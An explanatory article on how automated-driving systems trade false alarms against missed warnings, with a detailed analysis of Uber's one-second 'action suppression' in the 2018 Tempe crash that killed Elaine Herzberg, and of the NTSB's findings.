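# Alert suppression in automated driving: false alarms, missed warnings and driver trust

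## Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Alert suppression means designing a machine to withhold, delay or switch off an alert it would otherwise give. An alert can be any sound, light, message or vibration meant to make a person look, decide or act. Hospital staff, pilots and psychologists usually call this an "alarm". In driving, the subject concerns cars that partly drive themselves and depend on a person to catch their mistakes.

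Sensors in an automated car pick up many more doubtful objects than real dangers. If the software warns about every doubtful object, most of the alerts are false and the driver may stop heeding them. If it waits for firm evidence, the alert may come too late for the driver to brake. Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describe a fundamental trade-off in which more time and distance improve a driver's chance of avoiding a hazard, but providing that time means accepting more unnecessary alerts.

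### Who watches the road, and what each alert is about

Most cars that steer and control their own speed offer partial automation, which is Level 2 on the scale the industry uses, published by the engineering body SAE International. The driver of such a car must watch the road constantly and step in when the car gets something wrong, so "supervising driver" is a better name for the job. Developers intend an automated driving system to do the whole driving task on some roads with nobody watching. While a company is still testing one, a person usually sits behind the wheel and supervises it (Uber called its test staff "vehicle operators"). This job is much like the supervising driver's, but it won't exist in the finished product, which is one reason a developer might put little work into alerts for test staff.

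A hazard alert warns the driver that something on the road threatens a collision. The usual form is forward collision warning, which sounds when the car is closing too fast on whatever is ahead. The car gives an attention reminder when the driver seems not to be watching the road or holding the wheel, and a takeover request when the automation is about to stop driving and a person needs to take control. Automatic emergency braking is not an alert, because the car brakes by itself when its software computes that a collision is imminent, without anyone having to notice or understand anything first.

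Some mistakes in these functions are more serious than others. A needless attention reminder irritates the driver, but needless hard braking, which drivers call phantom braking, can cause a rear-end collision. A designer will therefore normally want firmer evidence before the car brakes than before it beeps.

### Four outcomes, one threshold

Campbell, Richard and colleagues (2007), in *Crash Warning System Interfaces*, wrote a set of design guidelines for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. They use a four-way scheme from signal detection theory, the statistical account of how to make yes-or-no decisions from noisy evidence:

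| | Real hazard | No hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

An alert that comes too late to be of use counts as a miss here.

For every object ahead, the software computes a score, such as the number of seconds before impact if nobody brakes, and sounds the alert once the score crosses a preset threshold. Real hazards mostly get more alarming scores than harmless objects do, but the two groups overlap. A pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb and one who is about to stop there can produce the same sensor readings for a second or more. Because of this overlap, any threshold the designer picks will miss some real hazards, set off some false alarms, or both.

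Changing the alert threshold reduces one type of error, false alarms or missed dangers, but increases the other. *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses* (Nadler, Young and Fisher) gives the example of a bus that warns its driver about pedestrians. If the warning comes two seconds before a predicted strike instead of three, false alarms fall but misses rise. To reduce both, the designer needs better evidence, from a better sensor or better software. Some hazards can't be detected at any setting. For example, a sensor cannot detect a pedestrian behind a van stopped at a crossing, though an attentive driver could guess that somebody might walk out.

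The scheme also puts different kinds of events in the same category. A forward collision warning that sounds on a bend because the radar has picked up the guardrail is a false alarm, since nothing was in the way. If the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway, and the warning sounds after the driver has seen the car slowing and lifted off the accelerator, it is a nuisance alert, which is technically correct but of no use.

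Researchers disagree on how to classify nuisance alerts. Campbell and colleagues count them as false alarms, while Nadler and colleagues count them as hits, arguing that drivers understand why they happen and that they seem to build trust. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) use "nuisance" for alerts set off by things like roadside objects, and would call the driveway alert "unnecessary". The guardrail alert is therefore a false alarm under one definition and a nuisance alert under another, so two published percentages may not cover the same events. The distinction also matters for behaviour, because drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator lost trust after random false alarms but not after unnecessary alerts that they could explain.

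The table's two columns, "hazard" and "no hazard", are not always separate conditions. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that what counts as a signal varies with context and over time, and they propose giving each event a value between clear presence and clear absence. A child standing near the kerb with a ball would fall somewhere in between. The yes-or-no version is good enough for the arithmetic that follows, as long as one remembers that somebody had to decide what counts as a hazard.

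### The base-rate arithmetic

The base rate is how often real hazards occur in the situations the system examines. In one hypothetical case, a real hazard occurs in one of every 10,000 situations. The detector looks excellent because it catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in only 1% of harmless situations.

If a million driving situations include 100 hazards, the other 999,900 are harmless. A detector that catches 99 of the hazards and also gives an alert in 1% of the harmless cases produces 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,098 alerts, 99 are true, or about one in 100.

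The general formula, with b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

share of alerts that are true = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Raising the hit rate barely increases the share of alerts that are true. If the system caught every hazard, the number of true alerts would rise from 99 to 100, and their share would stay at about 1%. The share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f, because f applies to the harmless cases, which vastly outnumber the hazards. For half of the alerts to be true, false alarms must fall to about 99 per million cases. That is a rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before.

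That figure assumes that the hit rate stays at 99% while false alarms fall, and a designer who only moves the threshold will not get that. In the textbook version of signal detection theory, the scores of hazards and of harmless objects each follow a bell curve of the same width. Raising the threshold on the detector above then gives these results (per million situations, 100 of them hazards):

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hazards caught | Share of alerts that are true |
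| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 94 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 65 | 87% |

With these numbers, making alerts right about half the time means missing 17 more of every 100 hazards. Real detectors do not follow bell curves this closely, especially at the extremes, but reducing false alerts generally means missing more hazards.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They acknowledged that the technology had improved, with cheap and reliable radars, less noisy sensors and accurate algorithms for particular crash types such as rear-end collisions, but argued that this would not be enough. Because collisions are so rare, even a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can have a low posterior probability (the probability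 of a collision given that the alarm has sounded), so that only a small proportion of its alarms signal a real impending collision. They made this case analytically and did not test it on drivers. Their claim that drivers dislike false warnings drew on experience with other technologies, but the arithmetic does not depend on that experience.

Parasuraman and Riley extended the point to automation in general. People commonly neglect or switch off a system because of its false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the balance between false alarms and missed warnings did not take the base rate into account.

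Field data fit the argument, though they are less extreme than the one-in-100 example. Campbell and colleagues describe a field test of forward collision warning in which 27% of the imminent alerts (those that call for immediate action) were true. Lees and Lee cite data from 66 drivers over 49,000 miles, with about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. In a study for NHTSA, researchers ran several warning algorithms on recordings of ordinary driving, and all the algorithms appeared to give alerts more often than drivers would accept.

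Campbell and colleagues recommend limiting false imminent alerts from forward collision warning to less than one a week for objects in the car's path and one a week for objects outside it. Their guidelines include an estimate that a driver gets only about 15 true imminent alerts a year. Even at those limits, a car would give roughly 104 false ones a year, so about one alert in eight would be true.

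In this literature, "false-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless situations that set off an alert or the share of alerts that are false. For the detector in the example above, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. Campbell and colleagues mention a recommendation, based on engineering judgment, that false alarms from an intersection warning should not exceed 10%. With one hazard in every 10,000 situations, that limit would allow 11 false alarms per million situations if it applies to the share of alerts, and almost 100,000 if it applies to the share of harmless situations.

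### When a false alert is worth it

Whether to suppress an alert depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed warning. A low share of true alerts is not enough by itself to justify suppression. Most smoke detector alarms come from cooking, but few people conclude that they should take their detectors down.

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, given everything the sensors have picked up. If the car gives an alert, the expected cost is the chance that there was no hazard times the cost of a false alarm: (1 − p) × C_false. If the car stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out to:

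warn when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A designer who follows the rule will therefore accept about 1,000 false alerts for each true one in borderline cases. The ratio over all alerts is better because many of them are based on stronger evidence. Under this rule, the detector in the table above catches 97 of the 100 hazards in a million situations and gives about 2,400 false alarms, or roughly 25 for each true alert. Braking gets a higher threshold than beeping because C_false is larger when a car brakes hard on an empty road than when it beeps.

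Nadler and colleagues work a similar calculation for buses, with made-up inputs. A pedestrian strike costs $2 million. The chance of a strike is 0.1% after a hit, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm. They compare three settings over 100 miles with ten real threats:

| Setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
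| Middle | 9 | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Loose | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle setting wins, and the inputs show why. Each false alarm costs $20,000, and turning a miss into a hit saves $198,000, so one rescued miss pays for nearly ten false alarms. Going from strict to middle costs one extra false alarm for one rescued miss. Going from middle to loose costs 17 extra false alarms for nine-tenths of a miss. (The formula counts only pedestrian strikes. It leaves out bus passengers hurt by hard braking, a danger that the same paper discusses.)

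The rule evaluates each alert as if the driver would respond to the next one in the same way regardless of what had happened before. Nadler and colleagues say that their example makes this assumption and that there is every reason to doubt it.

Lees and Lee, drawing on earlier work by Meyer, distinguish compliance, a driver's willingness to respond to warnings, from reliance, the willingness to depend on warnings to indicate threats. A driver who relies on the system relaxes their own watch while no alert sounds. A false alarm may lower compliance, making the driver less likely to respond to the next alert even if it is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

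An invented example shows how much the driver's response could matter. Suppose that after 2,400 false alarms a driver responds to only half of the true alerts. Of 100 hazards, 97 produce an alert and about 48 get a response. With the stricter setting, which gives 100 false alarms and catches 82 hazards, suppose the driver responds to nine alerts in ten, so 74 hazards get a response. The setting selected by the cost rule is now the worse one, although neither the sensor nor the cost of a crash has changed. The size of this problem depends on how steeply real drivers' responses fall, which has to be measured by experiment.

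However, Nadler and colleagues hypothesize that a driver who highly trusts a system because it rarely gives false alarms could come to rely on it and grow complacent, and would then be more likely to hit a pedestrian the system misses. If they are right, suppressing false alarms makes drivers more likely to comply with alerts, but reduced vigilance offsets some of that benefit.

The cost rule also assumes a single decision-maker, but a car with a supervising driver has two: the warning system and a driver who can see hazards too. An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning systems started from a model in which the driver and the warning mechanism decide independently but work as a team. The best warning threshold for the team generally differs from the best threshold for a detector on its own. Work on the dual-task performance consequences of imperfect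 alerting cites a result by Sorkin and Woods (1985) that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. Designers therefore need to account for the driver when they tune the detector.

### Ways to cut false alarms, and their prices

Designers have a fairly standard set of methods for getting rid of false alarms, and all of them except better sensing involve a trade-off.

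- Raise the threshold, so that weak evidence no longer sets off an alert. The price is more misses, as in the table of settings above.
- Wait for confirmation, so that an alert sounds only after the sensors have detected the object continuously for some minimum time. The price is time, which the driver needs for braking (Uber's test software in 2018 used a delay of this general kind).
- Ignore certain objects, speeds or places, for example by using a digital map to discount roadside structures. The price is that a real hazard in the ignored category gets no alert: two of the algorithms tested for NHTSA did not cover low speeds, which turned out to be a common setting for collisions.
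- Hold the alert back when the driver seems to have the matter in hand. A research programme at the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre, planned to delay the warning when a driver was attending to the car ahead, and perhaps to suppress its sound when the driver meant to overtake and the passing lane was open. The price is that the software can misread the driver, and a person can look straight at a car without taking in that it has stopped.
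- Grade the alerts, with a quiet cautionary stage before a loud imminent one. The price is more alerts in total, and a cautionary light does little for a driver who is looking elsewhere.
- Give the driver an off switch, or a control for volume or sensitivity. The price is that a driver who turned the system off after a run of false alarms has no warning when a real hazard comes.

Campbell and colleagues qualify the last two. They found mixed evidence on whether one-stage or two-stage warnings work better, and they suggest a single imminent alert where the main aim is to reach distracted drivers, or where false alarms from a second stage would seriously damage trust. For forward collision warning, they advise against using sound or vibration at the cautionary stage. They also cite a lane-change study in which drivers tolerated 42 false alarms an hour, probably because the alerts were small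 lights that they mostly did not notice. The guidelines allow drivers to adjust the warning time, but not below the minimum physically needed to avoid the collision.

Waiting to confirm a hazard uses up distance the driver needs to stop. In one test that Campbell and colleagues reproduce, drivers approached a stationary vehicle at 45 mph under instructions to brake hard at the last second, and they slowed at 0.41 g on average. At that rate a car needs about 50 metres to stop. A driver who fully expects the hazard takes about 0.65 seconds to start braking and travels another 13 metres in that time, so the alert has to come at least 63 metres before the obstacle. If the software takes one more second to confirm what it has detected, the car travels 20 of those metres before the alert, and the same driver, braking just as hard, hits the obstacle at about 28 mph. A driver surprised by the alert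 would take longer to react and would hit it faster.

In an experiment published by NHTSA, an early rear-end collision warning reduced the number of collisions by 80.7% compared with no warning, and a late one reduced it by 50.0%. But the early setting also produces more false and needless alerts in everyday driving, and the collision figures do not include how those alerts would affect drivers over months of use.

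## The Uber test car in Tempe: what was suppressed, and for how long

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and automated driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second and did not alert the operator until that second had passed.

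The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash largely from data Uber supplied. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked. The agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives more exact speeds and describes the operator's eye movements and tests of the brakes.

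### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on an 11.2-mile test loop and was travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg was walking across the car's path from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, about 380 feet before the next crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction |
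| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
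| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression ends and the alert sounds |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

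The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the system had trouble predicting where she would go.

The software predicted an object's movement from its tracking history (its previously detected positions) and a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was generally to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started again from a single position, which is too little to calculate speed or direction. Herzberg's label changed more than half a dozen times in under five seconds.

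Even when a label lasted for a moment, the tracking history under it was too short to help much. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second moves less than half a metre in that time, and the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles usually do.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept the same label on her for long enough.

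At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her partly in the car's lane, assumed she was stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later it reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and the steering plan no longer worked. The software then registered an emergency for the first time. The car was already slowing, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

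According to phone records, the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

### What action suppression did

Uber's name for the one-second hold was "action suppression". It worked in these steps:

1. The software recognised an emergency when preventing a collision would take either a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration of gravity) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is how quickly the deceleration itself builds up. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to get from no braking to 7 m/s².
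2. For one second, the system withheld the braking it had planned. Meanwhile the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator could take over by braking or steering. Nothing told her that the second had started.
3. If the hazard was still there after the second, and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
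4. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber suppressed planned braking. The alert was part of the last step, so it could not come until the one-second suppression ended.

The third step was hard to reach. The system entered suppression because its permitted braking was too weak to prevent a collision, and one second later the car would normally be much closer to the obstacle. A car travelling at 43 mph, 26 metres from a stationary object, must brake at 7 m/s² to stop in time (ignoring the jerk limit). After another second at that speed, it is about 7 metres away and would need about 26 m/s², nearly three times what the Volvo's brakes and tyres could deliver on that road. The car would brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second,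 for example because a car ahead had sped up again. Otherwise, avoiding a collision depended on the operator.

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. According to the NTSB, they were to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not when the system had made an error or misclassified an object. The operator therefore had to tell real emergencies from false ones, but the car did not alert her when it detected a possible emergency. An operator watching the road could still do this because she would see the pedestrian herself, but the car gave her no prompt to look up if she was looking at a phone.

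The car did have alerts for other purposes. It sounded one before leaving the mapped area, and a second if the operator had not taken over by then. It also sounded an alert when a sensor or the data recording failed.

### Why Uber wanted the wait

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the system would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car carry out unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It did not give driver trust or the cry-wolf effect as a reason.

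"False alarm" can mean a mistaken detection inside the software or a needless sound in the cabin, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors critique of the investigation, Green describes the wait as a delay to the takeover request, designed to reduce false alarms. The wait would have spared operators some needless sounds, but the false alarms Uber described to investigators were the kind that make a car brake or swerve.

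Uber had some grounds to worry about sudden braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Phantom braking can cause such collisions, but the NTSB's reports do not give the cause of these, so they are not evidence that false detections were to blame.

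An earlier explanation came from a leak. Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* cited a report by the technology news site The Information that Uber had tuned its software to react less to harmless objects, such as plastic bags, and had gone too far. This implies that the software dismissed Herzberg as debris. According to the NTSB's timeline, however, the software tracked her throughout but wrongly placed her outside the car's path.

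Whether the leak was wrong depends partly on what counts as tuning. Readers argued about this in the comments under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* on Brad Templeton's website. Some held that a deliberate one-second delay, introduced because of false detections, was the kind of over-correction the leak described. Others replied that a filter for false detections has to pick out the false ones, whereas Uber's delay applied to every detection that called for emergency braking. The latter description is closer to the design in the NTSB's documents. The system did use the delay to check the hazard, but the delay was the same whether or not the hazard was real.

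### Did the car alert the operator?

Published accounts of the suppression contradict each other. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 states, citing Uber, that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". It adds: "The system is not designed to alert the operator." Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) repeated that sentence on the day the NTSB released the report.

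The 2019 documents describe an alert after suppression, and the car's data include one 0.2 seconds before impact. These sources are more reliable than the NTSB's first account, which the agency had marked as subject to correction. The threshold for emergency braking also changed between the two accounts, from 6.5 to 7 m/s², as did the moment of recognition, from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact. The final report confirms that the operator got no alert when suppression began, so the early sentence is correct about that moment but wrong about the whole design.

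IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the opposite mistake, reporting that the system suppressed braking for a second "while simultaneously alerting" the operator and handing control back to her. That would have given her more than a second's notice, but she had a fifth of a second. The system also didn't have to hand control back, since she could take it at any time by steering or braking.

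### What a second of waiting removes

Waiting filters out many false detections because they are brief. A stray reflection may vanish after a few sensor readings, while a pedestrian will still be there, standing or walking.

Suppose false detections last 0.3 seconds on average and their durations follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share that lasts longer than t seconds is then e^(−t/0.3). For one second that is e^(−3.33), or 3.6%, so a one-second wait removes about 96% of them. The 0.3-second average is invented for this example and is not Uber's figure.

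| Wait (seconds) | False detections removed | Distance covered at 43 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 28% | 2 m |
| 0.3 | 63% | 6 m |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10 m |
| 1.0 | 96% | 19 m |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 38 m |

The car travels the same distance during each extra tenth of a second of suppression, but each tenth removes fewer false detections than the one before. The first half-second removes 81% of them, and the second removes only another 15%.

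Some false detections in real driving will not fit this curve. If the radar mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle, it may keep doing so until the car has passed underneath, so waiting does not help. Detection of a blowing plastic bag also lasts longer than a second, although the software may identify the bag if it has more time. The filter also depends on the software using the extra time well. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever the label changed, so it could lose some of the evidence it was waiting for.

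One commenter on Templeton's website thought that a wait of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds might be reasonable even in a car with nobody supervising. They argued that something that appears suddenly on a clear road is more likely to be a sensing error than a person. They did not think this applied in Tempe, where the software had been tracking an object in the next lane for several seconds. An object the software is already tracking needs less confirmation when it moves into the car's path.

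### Braking from 1.2 seconds

The following calculation estimates how much difference braking could have made when the software finally recognised the emergency. It is idealised and not a reconstruction. It assumes that the car was travelling at 43 mph, that Herzberg was 22 metres ahead and stayed in the same spot, and that the brakes responded instantly. The hardest braking considered is 0.92 g, which Tempe police found the car could average on that stretch of road.

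| Braking begins 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops after 20.5 m, just short of her |
| 7 m/s² at once | Hits her at about 17 mph |
| Deceleration building up at 5 m/s³ | Hits her at about 35 mph |

For the first two rows, the speed at impact comes from v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the starting speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance. In the third row, the deceleration increases steadily from zero, and the car reaches her after about 1.2 seconds, before the deceleration reaches even 7 m/s².

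The actual impact was at 39 mph. If Uber had removed the one-second wait and let the car brake within its existing limits, the impact speed would have fallen by only about 4 mph. The jerk limit did far more to weaken the braking than the limit on deceleration did. (Uber later raised it to 20 m/s³, and with that figure the car in the example hits her at about 23 mph.)

Even without the wait, the old design would not have braked hard at 1.2 seconds. No braking within its limits could have prevented the collision by then, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car would have gone straight to the last step, an alert and a gradual slowdown. A commenter on Templeton's website made a similar point, blaming the rule against braking more than the delay.

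Treating Herzberg as stationary is also too pessimistic in one respect, because she was walking towards the car's passenger side, and the damage was slightly towards that side. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have brought the car to her position about 0.4 seconds later than it did, giving her time to walk about another half a metre. That might have taken her clear of the car or left her at its corner. Under the jerk limit, the car would have arrived only a few hundredths of a second later, which is too little to matter.

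Full braking at 0.92 g, begun immediately, would have stopped the car with about a metre and a half to spare. The car was covering that distance in less than a tenth of a second, so even a delay that long would have led to a collision. If the car had waited 0.3 seconds before braking fully, the impact would have been at about 20 mph.

### What an earlier alert could have given the operator

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have helped little. The operator looked up on her own about one second before impact, so the alert would have gained her perhaps 0.2 seconds. She then took nearly a second to turn the wheel. Even a driver who braked fully after 0.65 seconds, the reaction time Campbell and colleagues give for someone who fully expects the hazard, would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 mph. Green criticises the system for issuing no takeover request at 1.2 seconds. His more important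 criticism is that it issued none about five seconds before impact, when it could not identify the object ahead.

How early would an alert have had to come? From the distances, the last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car was about 1.1 seconds before impact. The alert would have to come earlier than that by however long the operator took to react:

| Time from alert to full braking | Latest useful alert | What the software was predicting then |
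| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 seconds | 1.8 seconds before impact | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds before impact | Bicycle, stationary outside the car's path |
| 3 seconds | 4.1 seconds before impact | Vehicle, stationary outside the car's path |

The NTSB put the deadline for braking earlier, at about two seconds before impact. It calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop and appears to have subtracted this from the time remaining. But a car braking to a stop travels only about half as far in that time as it would at a steady speed, so the driver could have started braking almost a second later and still stopped in time. The NTSB's estimate that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond is therefore somewhat conservative.

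The three-second row is based on the operator's own behaviour. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automated driving system was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. That was a routine handover, and she might have reacted faster to an alert that clearly meant danger. It was also a single event, so it gives only a rough idea of how long she would have needed.

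The software was not predicting a collision at any of the times in the table. To help her, Uber would have needed an alert triggered by uncertainty about an object, even without a predicted collision. There were several reasons for uncertainty by then: something was in the next lane, its label kept changing, and its predicted motion switched between standing still and driving along.

Such an alert runs into the base-rate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had trouble classifying a harmless object once a mile. An operator would hear 11 needless alerts on each lap of the test route. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times and would have heard about 800. Around 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along that road, and ten years of crash records for the stretch listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were much more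 common than such crashes, though. Uber's operators encountered them routinely and trained for them, so an alert about a person in the road would often have been correct even when no collision was coming.

A narrower alert might have been tolerable, such as one limited to unidentified objects in the next lane when the car was travelling above a certain speed. The car could also have slowed slightly and silently. Neither option requires the software to identify the object. Slowing slightly adds a few seconds to the trip and is much less dangerous than a false emergency stop.

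The commenters on Templeton's website also disagreed about whether to alert the operator during the suppressed second. One wanted an audible alarm and mild braking as soon as suppression began, so that the operator could take over. Another replied that an inattentive operator could not take over within a second, and that the sound would only be annoying in the 99% of cases where it was false, though that percentage was a guess. In the exponential example above, an alert at the start of the second would sound for every false detection, and an alert at the end for only 3.6% of them. The late alert is much more likely to be true, but in Tempe it came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

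Whether the car should have alerted the operator when the wait began depends partly on what the wait was for. A wait that only gives the software time to check its own detection can be short and silent. Uber's was also meant to give the operator time to take over, which makes the case for alerting her much stronger.

Green argues that the operator was entitled to expect a timely takeover request, because an automated driving system that lets people stop watching the road must issue one when it meets a problem. But Uber's instructions required her to keep watching, so her formal job did not depend on an alert. Green replies that no human could stay that attentive for 73 laps. He also doubts that every normal driver watching the road would have avoided the crash.

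### Why Volvo's own warning and brakes were off

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold together as City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both features worked when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo had made this possible for Uber.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so either system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. And the module that controlled the brakes had no way to prioritize one command over the other if Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's software both sent brake commands.

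Uber said it switched off Volvo's systems because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Fortune reported that Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, but the preliminary report gives that as the reason Uber's own system did not make emergency stops. Uber's worry about false detections led to the one-second wait.

Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's alert. By the distances above, that would have left the operator about 1.4 seconds to look up and brake fully, which is tight for someone absorbed in a phone but possible.

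If the operator had done nothing, Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 simulated variations, the car avoided Herzberg because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and its results are hard to reconcile with the limits that the NTSB lists for City Safety. The pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. In the simulation, the car was travelling at nearly 44 mph when braking began, and slowing it to below 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph. However, a physical test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing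 a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority in which circumstances.

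## How Uber's design was judged

In its final report, the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because developers should expect an automated driving system to raise false alarms and miss objects. It criticized Uber for keeping too few other protections in case the one-second wait went wrong. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company.

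### The missing layers of protection

The NTSB reasoned that a developer who tests unfinished software on public roads must work out how it is likely to fail and add layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. The agency then examined the layers that Uber had or could have had.

The NTSB's criticism began with how Uber's software handled pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of doing so. The NTSB accepted that classifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, but it faulted Uber for failing to manage a limitation the company should have anticipated.

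On braking, the NTSB judged that suppression reduced safety, particularly in combination with Uber's rule against braking hard merely to soften a crash.

Arithmetic shows that if Uber had removed both the wait and the rule against softening a crash, the car would have hit Herzberg only about 4 mph slower. Removing the wait alone would not have led to hard braking at all. If Uber had removed only the rule, hard braking would have started when the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, and under Uber's jerk limit it would have taken less than 1 mph off the car's speed. In its formal finding, the NTSB nevertheless named only the rule, which made almost no difference in Tempe as long as the wait stayed in place.

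Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could have provided another layer of protection. The NTSB accepted that Uber had technical reasons for switching them off, but found that the company had not replaced all their functions. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then fitted a tablet that made logging easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB objected that a second person could spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. A lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

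Brad Templeton, who has driven prototype self-driving cars, argued in 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* (May 2018) that the second person could also have served as an alert. Somebody watching the software's output could see it repeatedly reclassifying an object and tell the driver to look out. Templeton called this a slower but smarter version of an audible alert, and he thought Uber had removed it without replacing it. In Tempe, the software's label for Herzberg was changing for about four seconds before the crash, so a colleague could have noticed the changes but would have had little time to speak up.

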